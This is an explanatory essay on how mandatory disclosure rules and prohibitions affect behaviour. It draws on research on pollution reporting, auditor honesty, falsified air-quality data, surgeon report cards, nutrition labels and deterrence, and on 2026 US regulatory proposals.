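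Rising pay after a disclosure rule would not prove that a ratchet exists. Companies may be growing, or competing harder for good managers.

### American policy in 2026

The SEC is now trying to reduce what companies must disclose. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting them replace their quarterly reports with a single half-year report on a new Form 10-S, though quarterly reporting would remain the default. The law firm Morgan Lewis says the aim is to lower compliance costs while preserving the core requirements.

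Many professional readers oppose the change. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two other industry bodies warned that it would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and clients. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the proposal, says in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the SEC received more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed. The proposal was still pending in late November, when four Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that it overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

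If investors treat a switch to half-yearly reports as bad news, healthy companies will keep reporting quarterly and few will switch. Comparing the two groups afterwards would probably reveal little, because companies would have chosen their own group, as Benston's companies did. A mine owner that switched would publish its table of violations twice a year instead of four times, but the proposal would keep the separate 8-K filings for imminent danger orders.

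On 29 May 2026 the SEC also proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules completely, describing them in its fact sheet as bad policy and an overreach of its legal authority. The rules, which never took effect, would have required companies to report how climate risks affected their strategy and prospects, along with some emissions data. The SEC adopted them in March 2024, suspended them a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending them in court in March 2025, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). Chemnick's *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (2026) reports that managers of public pension funds asked the agency to keep them because the rules provide information that investors cannot always get elsewhere.

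Companies would still have to disclose some climate risks without the SEC's climate disclosure rules. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that existing law covers any climate matter that is "material", which broadly means important to a reasonable investor. A company may therefore have to disclose in its annual report that a factory is likely to flood. It would have to disclose harm that the factory does to other people only if that harm could affect the company's investors, for example through a lawsuit.

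When it announced the proposal, the SEC said that disclosure duties should avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". That principle would rule out much of what made the mine safety requirement valuable. The SEC cannot drop that requirement on its own, because Congress wrote it into the statute, but it has more freedom over its own rules. One of these lets shareholders put formal proposals to a shareholder vote. The result does not bind the company, but managers can feel pressure to take it seriously. According to Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, the SEC now wants to scrap this rule as well. Without it, investors who dislike what they read could still sell their shares, but they would lose one of the main ways to press for change while keeping them.

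## Pollution and emissions reporting

Pollution is a hard test for disclosure rules because a family living downwind of a factory, unlike an investor, usually has no shares to sell, and it usually buys nothing from the factory. Several studies still find that plants emitted less once their figures became public, typically by 7% or 8% for greenhouse gases. It is less certain that companies emitted less overall, because some moved emissions to plants that did not have to report.

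### What the Toxics Release Inventory records

In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A plant in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten employees and, in one year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds of one. It files a separate form for each chemical, stating how much it released into the air, water and land, and how much it recycled, treated, burned for energy or sent to another site. Plants do not have to install monitors and may report reasonable estimates.

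EPA published the first figures in June 1989. By 1995, releases of the covered chemicals had fallen by 45%, according to a study by Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke that Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues cite in *Under Pressure*. Fung and O'Rourke credited much of the drop to citizens who looked up local factories and pressured the polluters.

The 45% fall is weak evidence that publication reduced releases. Many plants had no figures from before the law, and governments were tightening prohibitions on some of the same chemicals. For instance, an international treaty was phasing out several ozone-depleting solvents on the list, and in 1990 Congress ordered stricter limits on toxic air pollution. Linda Bui studied oil refineries and concluded that their lower toxic releases may have been partly a by-product of older rules on other pollutants.

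The reporting threshold can also exaggerate a fall in releases. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent in one year and releases 6,000 pounds of it, then uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases 5,700. Its releases have fallen by only 300 pounds, but the public total drops by 6,000 because the plant now uses less than the 10,000-pound threshold and files no report. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that plants dropping below the thresholds could account for up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts.

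Totals by weight also hide differences in toxicity. If a plant replaces 100 tonnes of a mild solvent with 5 tonnes of one that is fifty times as toxic, its reported releases fall by 95% and it looks better in a newspaper ranking of local factories by weight, but its toxicity-weighted total rises from 100 to 250.

### Investors' reaction and the plants that improved fastest

The evidence is firmer that investors learned something new from the inventory. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton compared each company's stock return on the day EPA first published the figures with the return predicted by its usual relationship to the market. On average, the companies in the inventory lost $4.1 million in market value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with larger releases.

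*Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose shares fell most when their pollution figures came out went on to cut their releases more than others in their industries. Investors may have been expecting lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter laws. The finding suggests that the fall in share price prompted the cuts, but a company with an unusually bad first year might well have reported a better one later even if its share price had not moved.

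*Toxics Release Information* (Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova, 1998) followed chemical companies through several more years of publication. After losing market value, companies reduced the releases on their own sites, which was the figure that attracted the most attention. But they sent more waste to other sites, and the total they generated hardly changed. Sending waste to a competent treatment plant may still be better than releasing it into a river.

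*How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2013) found that plants improved especially fast if they were close to their company's headquarters or had sister plants nearby, above all sister plants in the same industry. One plausible reason is that managers can visit a nearby plant and copy what works there. Large plants improved more slowly than small ones in sparsely populated areas, where a big employer can more easily resist pressure, but not in densely populated areas.

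Doshi and colleagues also found that plants belonging to private companies improved more than those belonging to listed ones. This counts against the idea that share prices drove the clean-up, since private companies have no share price to protect. But all the plants in the study had to report, so it is better evidence of which plants respond to disclosure than of how much disclosure achieves overall.

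### Two years of greenhouse gas figures that nobody saw

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program allows a better test, because plants had to measure their emissions for two years before EPA published any figures. From January 2010, the program covered most industrial plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The energy used by 2,200 American homes produces about that much. More than 6,200 plants reported 3.2 billion tonnes for 2010, roughly half the national total, and many had to give figures for individual boilers and furnaces. EPA put the 2010 data online on 11 January 2012.

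Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American plants with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. After the American plants began publishing theirs, their emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of the Canadian plants. The fall did not come only from producing less or moving work abroad. The plants' owners also increased capital spending, which is consistent with buying more efficient equipment.

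Tomar's explanation is that managers used the data to compare their plants with those of rivals. Within industries, the spread in plants' emissions narrowed by 20% to 31%. Plants that emitted more per unit of output than their peers later made larger cuts.

Plants with high emissions might have been due for new equipment anyway, so Tomar checked whether their cuts were linked to the figures managers could see at the time. In early 2012 a manager could look up a rival's emissions for 2010 but not for 2011, because EPA had not yet published the newer figures. If dirty plants were improving for unrelated reasons, the unpublished figures should have predicted their cuts at least as well as the published ones, but only the published figures predicted them. The cuts were also larger at plants whose owners often looked up competitors' financial filings, a practice that suggests they routinely watched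 their rivals.

A manager may learn from comparison that a cut is possible, but still needs a reason to pay for it. Tomar found larger cuts in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, and at plants linked to their member of Congress by campaign contributions. He interprets this as a sign that companies worried about future legislation. EPA had set up the programme partly to gather data for such laws, including a possible price on carbon. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The part of EPA's database meant for advanced users received just over 100,000 page views between January 2013 and June 2020, or about 37 a day, so a large public readership probably did not cause the cuts.

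Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had little effect. Tomar found no significant fall in carbon dioxide emissions when plants began measuring and reporting privately to EPA. If knowing their own figures had been enough to make managers cut emissions, the fall should have started then. But Tomar had no reported emissions data for 2008 and 2009 and had to estimate the figures statistically, so this result is less certain than the 7.9%. The programme also set no limits on emissions, and private reports might have more effect where a regulator uses them to enforce limits or decide on permits.

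Cheaper natural gas may also explain some of the fall. American gas prices dropped to their lowest level in about a decade in the spring of 2012, a few months after EPA published the first data. Burning gas releases much less carbon dioxide than burning coal. Tomar allowed for different trends in each industry, but the same industry may have had more coal to replace in the United States than in Canada.

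### How a plant's improvement can vanish for its owner

Power companies can improve a plant's figures unusually easily by moving generation to another plant, because customers cannot tell which plant their electricity came from. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) compared power plants that had to report under the programme with plants that did not. The reporting plants lowered their emission rate, the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity, by 7%. The effect was stronger at plants owned by listed companies, and they concluded that pressure from the public or shareholders was a main cause. Tomar found little sign of such pressure across industry, so economists still disagree about which readers of the reports influenced emissions.

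Yang and colleagues also found that companies with plants above and below the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold were shifting emissions to the plants below it, which did not have to report. In a later version of the paper, they looked at each owner's plants together and found no reduction at the firm level.

For example, a hypothetical company has two plants. Plant A has a coal boiler that releases 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) and a gas turbine that releases half a tonne. Plant B is small and burns only coal, also at 1 tonne per MWh. Only Plant A emits enough to be required to report. After the rule takes effect, the company shifts 10,000 MWh of generation from Plant A's coal boiler to Plant B.

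| | Electricity before (MWh) | CO₂ before (tonnes) | Tonnes per MWh before | Electricity after (MWh) | CO₂ after (tonnes) | Tonnes per MWh after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A (reports) | 50,000 | 40,000 | 0.80 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 0.75 |
| Plant B (does not report) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.00 |
| Whole company | 60,000 | 50,000 | 0.83 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 0.83 |

Plant A's emission rate falls by 6.25%, close to the effect that Yang and colleagues measured. Plant B's rate stays the same, so a researcher who uses it as the comparison will attribute the full 6.25% fall to the rule. A researcher who compares total emissions will overestimate the effect even more, because Plant A's fall by 25% while Plant B's double. Without anyone filing a false report, the company still emits 50,000 tonnes, and Plant B, at 20,000, is still below the threshold.

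The shift can even increase pollution, because small plants are often older and less efficient. If Plant B released 1.1 tonnes per MWh, the company's total would rise from 51,000 to 52,000 tonnes while its published figures improved.

Bauckloh and colleagues avoided this problem by studying each company's direct emissions worldwide from 2007 to 2016. Moving production between a company's own plants does not change that figure. They matched American companies subject to the programme with similar ones that were not. Emissions relative to company size fell more at the companies in the programme, but total emissions did not. Growth can produce this result. If a company's sales rise by 10% and its emissions stay the same, its emissions per dollar of sales fall by about 9%.

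The reductions Tomar found may still be real despite these findings. A cement company can't easily move production to a kiln small enough to escape reporting, and higher capital spending is hard to explain if owners were only shifting emissions between plants. But his estimate concerns individual plants, and the research on whole companies gives little reason to believe that total emissions fell by close to 7.9%. A legislator could reduce the incentive to shift emissions by requiring each owner to report its total, including its small plants.

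### Carbon figures in British annual reports

In 2013, the UK adopted a rule requiring listed companies incorporated there to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, including those from the electricity they buy. They must also publish their emissions as a ratio, such as tonnes per pound of sales. Large industrial sites in Europe already reported their direct emissions to a public register under the EU's emissions trading system, in which companies need a permit for every tonne they emit. Before the UK rule, an investor who wanted a company's total had to work out which sites it owned and add up their emissions.

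*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used the register to compare UK-listed companies with listed companies in other European countries over ten years, counting each company's sites across Europe. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions fell by about 10% relative to sales and about 13% relative to production costs. Their gross margins did not change significantly, so the cuts do not seem to have been very expensive.

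The design has advantages over studies that rely on companies' annual reports. The register existed before the rule, and independent verifiers check its figures. Moving production between two European sites in the register would also leave the company's total unchanged. Downar and colleagues had no data on sites outside Europe, so they could not rule out shifts to those sites, but they cite other research that found no sign of them.

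As with the American mine safety records, much of the information was already public, but companies changed their behaviour after they had to put it in a report that investors read. More than two-thirds of the affected companies had also been reporting to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme without binding standards. Downar and colleagues suggest that unravelling had been incomplete, and that the rule completed it by making every listed company publish its total. Companies with many sites, several lines of business or a large share of emissions abroad cut their emissions less, perhaps because their totals are harder to manage.

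In April 2013 the British government also began taxing the carbon in fuel that power stations burn, which gave British generators a reason to cut emissions even without a disclosure rule. The new reporting regulations also covered other environmental matters, which Downar and colleagues acknowledge could have contributed. The 8% is good evidence that companies responded to something in 2013, and carbon reporting is a likely cause but not the only possible one.

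### The proposal to end American reporting

The US EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, proposed in September 2025, would permanently end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories, including power plants, refineries and cement works. For most of the oil and gas industry, it would suspend reporting until 2034, when a federal charge on methane emissions is due to start. Plants would not have to report anything they emitted after 2024.

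EPA has still not made a final decision on its proposal to repeal greenhouse gas reporting requirements. Plants were due to report their 2025 emissions by 31 March 2026, but in February the agency moved the deadline to 30 October. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, reported that the agency expected to finish the repeal by then. On 8 October, with the repeal unfinished, it issued a rule moving the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, and said it needed more time to consider comments on the proposal (EPA, 2026). The duty to report still exists, but more than 8,000 emitters and suppliers do not have to submit their 2025 figures until nearly a year after the original date. Some states are meanwhile expanding their own reporting rules, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

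EPA estimates that its proposal would save $303 million a year, $256 million of it in oil and gas. It says in *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) that the programme has no material impact on its mission of improving health and the environment. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the programme reduces emissions. If Tomar's 7.9% reduction applied to all 3.2 billion tonnes that plants reported for 2010, the programme would be preventing about 250 million tonnes a year, and reporting would cost little more than a dollar per tonne prevented, not counting what plants spent on the cuts. If owners mostly moved emissions to smaller plants, as Yang and colleagues found for electricity, the spending on reporting would have produced little besides better data.

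Many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the programme. Santarsiero and Braun (2026), in *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data*, used government records to show that the industry was also lobbying to weaken a 2024 revision of the methane rules. The revision changes how companies calculate leaks and makes them count some that had gone unreported. One consultant predicted that it would raise reported methane by about 16%, and another that some companies' figures would rise fourfold to tenfold. A company could therefore report a large increase even if no more gas escaped than the year before. Similarly, a looser method would lower the industry's reported emissions even if companies fixed no leaks.

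Repeal would make the programme's effect harder to study. If plants emitted more once they no longer had to publish their emissions, that would support Tomar's finding, but in most industries repeal would also eliminate the data needed to detect the increase. Power stations are the main exception, because the larger ones must also report carbon dioxide under older air pollution law.

### Water reports in the post

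Readers of a disclosure have a more personal reason to care about local pollution than about global warming. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on the contaminants in their tap water and any breaches of federal standards. Few households can change supplier the way diners can avoid a restaurant with a poor grade, so customers who are alarmed have to complain or vote for someone who will spend more on treatment.

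Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers had to mail an annual water quality report to every customer, while smaller ones could use less direct methods, such as a newspaper notice. Suppliers that had to mail the report reduced their violations of drinking water standards by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

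These are very large effects for a leaflet. Customers receive the report at home without having to look for it, which may help explain why it achieved more than a government database usually does. Federal law also already prohibited suppliers from exceeding set limits on the contaminants, and the report listed any violations, so customers did not have to decide for themselves how much arsenic was too much.

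Some of the improvement may exist only in the records, because suppliers take the water samples themselves. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found that some suppliers avoided violating the bacteria standard, which allowed up to 5% of samples to test positive, by taking extra samples. A supplier with 3 positive samples out of 40 has a rate of 7.5%, but if it takes 25 more and all are clean, the rate falls to 4.6% without the water becoming any safer.

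### Fracking and the salt in rivers

River monitors can avoid this problem. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Much of the water comes back up, often very salty, and can reach streams through spills and leaks. From 2010, many American states required operators to publish details of their wells and the chemicals they pumped into them.

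In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon measured river concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater. The concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after the disclosure rules took effect, and stayed lower. Most of the improvement came from cleaner operation rather than less drilling. Operators polluted less for each unit of oil and gas they produced, spilled less and used fewer hazardous chemicals.

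Operators can understate pollution in their own reports, but they can't easily change readings that someone else takes downstream. The study uses such readings, which makes it some of the best evidence that a disclosure rule reduced pollution. States adopted the rules at different times, which helps to separate the rules' effect from national changes such as a fall in the oil price. But states were also tightening other drilling rules in these years, and the health benefit is uncertain. Earlier work by the same three researchers found that fracking raised salt levels in rivers only slightly, and that the levels stayed well below federal drinking-water limits.

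Bonetti and colleagues attribute the improvement to public pressure. Local groups and journalists could now find out who was drilling nearby and what they were using, and the rules made it easier to organise campaigns. Ten thousand households near a gas field have much more to gain from acting together than ten thousand people worried about the climate, whose local power plant contributes a tiny fraction of the problem.

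Competitors also read the fracking reports. *Learning by Viewing?*, by Fetter, Steck and colleagues, found that after one state's disclosure law took effect, companies chose more similar chemicals, as if they were copying one another. Companies that chose carefully whom to copy got more gas from their wells. But the most productive companies experimented less, since competitors could now see which chemicals they used.

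## False reports, avoidance and the checking of disclosures

Fracking operators could not alter salt readings that someone else took downstream, but most disclosure rules rely on figures that firms produce themselves. A firm can improve its figures without improving its conduct by misstating them, changing what it counts or turning away cases that would make its figures look bad. Verification, an independent check that a disclosure is true, can catch misstatements if the checker has reason to be honest. It is less useful when a firm changes what it counts or turns cases away, because every number in the report may still be accurate.

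### Auditors who depend on the polluter

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits a year. The auditor sends the report to the plant and to the regulator, which is supposed to use it to enforce legal limits. But these auditors have the same conflict of interest as financial auditors, since a strict auditor may lose the client.

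Many auditors appeared not to be taking all the measurements, judging by their prices. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants, assigned each an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors instead earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

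The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors under that system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

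Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not just from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, mostly because water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For organic waste, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11.

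The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of plants complying with the limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. The experiment is strong evidence that honest reports can reduce pollution when a regulator acts on them, but it doesn't show what they would achieve without limits or penalties.

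### Leaving out the polluted hours

In China, local governments misreported air pollution. Officials' promotion depended partly on meeting air quality targets, and their own environmental bureaus sent pollution readings to the central government, which did not check them. The central government then ordered cities to connect their monitoring stations to an automatic system that published readings in real time, with deadlines between January 2013 and November 2014. The instruments for measuring PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same, so the switch should not have changed the reported levels.

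*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the post-switch average, but satellite measurements of haze did not. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from lowering the other figures.

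A bureau could lower its PM10 figure by inventing a number or by leaving out polluted hours. The old rules required only 12 hours of readings for a daily average. Suppose the air contains 80 micrograms of PM10 for half the day and 160 for the other half. The true average is 120, but a bureau that leaves out the polluted half can report 80 using only accurate readings. The new rules require 20 hours, so the lowest average it could report would be

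(12 × 80 + 8 × 160) ÷ 20 = 112.

The minimum number of days of data needed for an annual average rose from 60 to 324. Greenstone and colleagues found that these stricter minimums alone could not explain the jump, but did not measure how much of it came from omitted hours and how much from invented numbers.

Firms can also change what they count. Some American power companies, for example, shifted emissions to plants below the reporting threshold, and some Massachusetts water suppliers offset bad samples by taking extra clean ones. An auditor checking each figure would find nothing false in either case. A rule can prevent this by fixing in advance what a firm must count, such as all its plants or a set number of samples.

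Reported PM10 jumped by a statistically significant amount in 33 of the 74 Chinese cities with enough data to study separately. Under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. After the switch, online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled. The government was also publicising air pollution at the time, so better data may not explain the whole increase.

### Patients whom surgeons turn away

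In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery. It added rates for each surgeon in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse. But a surgeon who examines a patient can often see risks that are missing from the records.

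Suppose 200 patients have identical records, and the state's formula gives each a 4% risk of death. A surgeon can tell that half of them have a 2% risk and the other half a 6% risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about eight patients die, as the formula predicts. If the surgeon turns away the riskier half, about two of the other 100 die, when the formula predicts four. The surgeon's death rate is then half the predicted rate, even though the surgeon is no more skilful.

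Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, comparing changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Data on bypass operations leave out patients whom surgeons refuse, so the researchers also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can't easily turn heart attack patients away.

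After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, as measured by their hospital care in the previous year, but heart attack patients as a group were not. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but the whole increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had been in hospital, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than two percentage points from 9.4%. The evidence on deaths in this group is less clear, since one version of the analysis showed an increase of 0.8 percentage points and another showed no significant change.

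The report cards also led more of the sickest patients to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. But hospital spending rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as those studies had, they too found that deaths fell. Some of that apparent improvement probably came from providers refusing risky patients.

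Later research suggests that surgeons also improved. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information from the cards about their own performance as to the prospect of gaining or losing patients. Surgeons may want to do better once they see how they compare, like plant managers who discover that a rival emits less.

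If so, a state could send surgeons their results privately and give them less reason to refuse risky patients. But Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites work by Dranove and colleagues and by Chen and Meinecke to argue that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them. Kolstad's evidence can't settle this, because surgeons may have cared about their results partly because Pennsylvania's cards were public.

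A better measure would reduce the incentive to refuse patients. Pennsylvania later published results for heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery. A hospital can't improve these results merely by refusing to operate on the sickest of these patients.

### Nutrition labels that few people test

American nutrition labels have become a standard example of disclosure without enforcement. Shen, Liu and colleagues use them in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) to warn legislators who want similar labels for AI training data. They write that 48% of products in a 1994 random sample misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won only two court injunctions over misleading labels from 1998 to 2008.

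Both figures trace back to *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report attributes the 1994 results to *Analytical Data and Label Review of 300 Food Products*, a laboratory study by the Life Sciences Research Office. The FDA repeated the study in 1996.

| | Outside the permitted range, 1994 | Outside the permitted range, 1996 |
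|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Iron | 32% | 31% |
| All nutrient values tested | 13% | 9% |

The well-known 48% is therefore two separate results, one for each vitamin. Both were among the worst in a survey that found most values acceptable. The first test also took place in the year the labelling rules came into force. Some errors may have been unintentional, since natural vitamin levels vary with soil and weather, though the rules allow for this by accepting as little as 80% of the stated amount. Vitamin C labels became much more accurate within two years, but those for vitamin A and iron barely improved.

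The count of two injunctions covers fiscal years 1998 to 2007. One, in 2003, stopped a supplement maker from making claims on its labels that only drugs may carry. The other, in 2006, concerned a bakery that had broken FDA rules for twenty years. Neither case was a simple dispute over a vitamin figure. The FDA also used milder tools, with actions that led to 21 product seizures over the same ten years and, from 2002 to 2007, 463 warning letters that cited labelling violations.

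Still, the FDA did little to check whether the numbers were true. In *Nutrition Labeling* (1994), GAO had already warned that government laboratories would test few labels and that reading a label can't reveal whether its nutrient values are accurate. By 2007 the FDA was responsible for more than 65,000 American food companies, of which it and the states inspected about 14,600. The FDA had done no random testing since the 1990s. From 2000 to 2006 it tested 1,651 products and found violations in 24%. That figure doesn't measure how accurate labels are in general, because inspectors often chose products that already looked wrong, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar.

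Competitors can sue over a misleading label, but Shen and colleagues note that consumers cannot under federal law. The FDA later told GAO that it was publishing its warning letters, seizures, injunctions and inspection results. Publication may embarrass companies the agency catches, but it does not affect those whose products nobody tests.

### Choosing, re-checking and punishing

An auditor is more likely to report honestly if the company being audited can't choose or dismiss them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but it did not.

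Independent pay is not enough by itself. Los Angeles County pays its restaurant inspectors, yet they still appear to overlook violations when a restaurant would otherwise narrowly miss an A. In Gujarat, a plant could have bribed an auditor it had not chosen, and random re-checks made that riskier. If an auditor falsifies one report and each report has a 20% chance of a re-check, the auditor will probably escape. If the auditor falsifies ten, the chance of at least one re-check is

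1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A modest number of re-checks can therefore deter routine lying, though an occasional false report may still go undetected. The visits need to be unannounced, because a plant that knows the date can run its pollution controls only on that day.

The penalty has to be larger when checks are rare. Suppose a false report saves a firm £50,000 and a check always exposes it. If the chance of a check is 20%, the penalty has to exceed £250,000 to make lying unprofitable. If the chance is 1%, it has to exceed £5 million. A court may be unwilling to impose a penalty that large, and a small firm may be unable to pay it.

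Auditors also need a reason to be accurate. In Gujarat, the pollution they reported rose sharply when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the bonuses influenced their reports. The evidence for the bonuses is weaker than for the new system as a whole, because they started at the same time for every auditor in it. Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business.

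Before the experiment, Gujarat could already strip dishonest auditors of their certificates, but this severe penalty had not been enough to keep them honest. The regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them, so auditors had little reason to fear getting caught.

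## How prohibitions work and what they have achieved

Like Gujarat's audit rule, a prohibition does little if the people it covers don't expect to get caught, but it can achieve a great deal if they do. Bans and limits took almost all the lead out of petrol and ended most production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Prohibition in the United States cut drinking sharply at first but lost much of its effect within a few years. Bans on plastic bags have reduced litter, although shoppers replaced some of the banned bags with other kinds.

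### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A firm that cares only about profit will obey a prohibition if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

"Detection" covers everything that has to happen before the firm pays. Suppose a factory saves £200,000 a year by tipping solvent into a river instead of treating it (the figures are invented). Inspectors visit one factory in ten each year. When they visit one that dumps solvent, they find the evidence half the time, and they win 80% of the cases they bring. The penalty is £2 million, so the factory can expect to pay

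0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 × £2,000,000 = £80,000 a year.

That is less than half of what it saves, so it keeps dumping. The penalty would have to exceed £5 million to deter it, and a small factory could not pay that much.

Better information would deter dumping in cases where a bigger fine would not. If a sensor in the river always detected the solvent, the chance of paying would rise from 4% to 80%, and any penalty above £250,000 would deter dumping. But a sensor downstream of ten factories would show only that at least one of them was dumping. If no test could detect the solvent, the chance of paying would be zero and no fine would deter anyone. A prohibition therefore depends on information as much as a disclosure rule does, though only the regulator needs to have it.

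Firms often obey the law even when, by this calculation, they would be better off breaking it. In the 1980s the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that most American plants complied with pollution law most of the time, even though inspections were rare and fines small. Some managers comply simply because it is the law, and some expect inspectors to return more often after a first offence. Others may fear consequences beyond the fine, such as bad publicity.

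### Publicity for safety violations

A press release policy at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) provided a test of how much publicity matters. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, enough to cover less than 1% of the country's eight million regulated workplaces. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. An earlier regional version of the policy was already in effect that April when OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

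Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared inspections just above the cut-off with those just below it. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within about five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, and fewer of their workers were injured. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement in compliance from one press release. A 2017 draft of the paper gave "at least 40", so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

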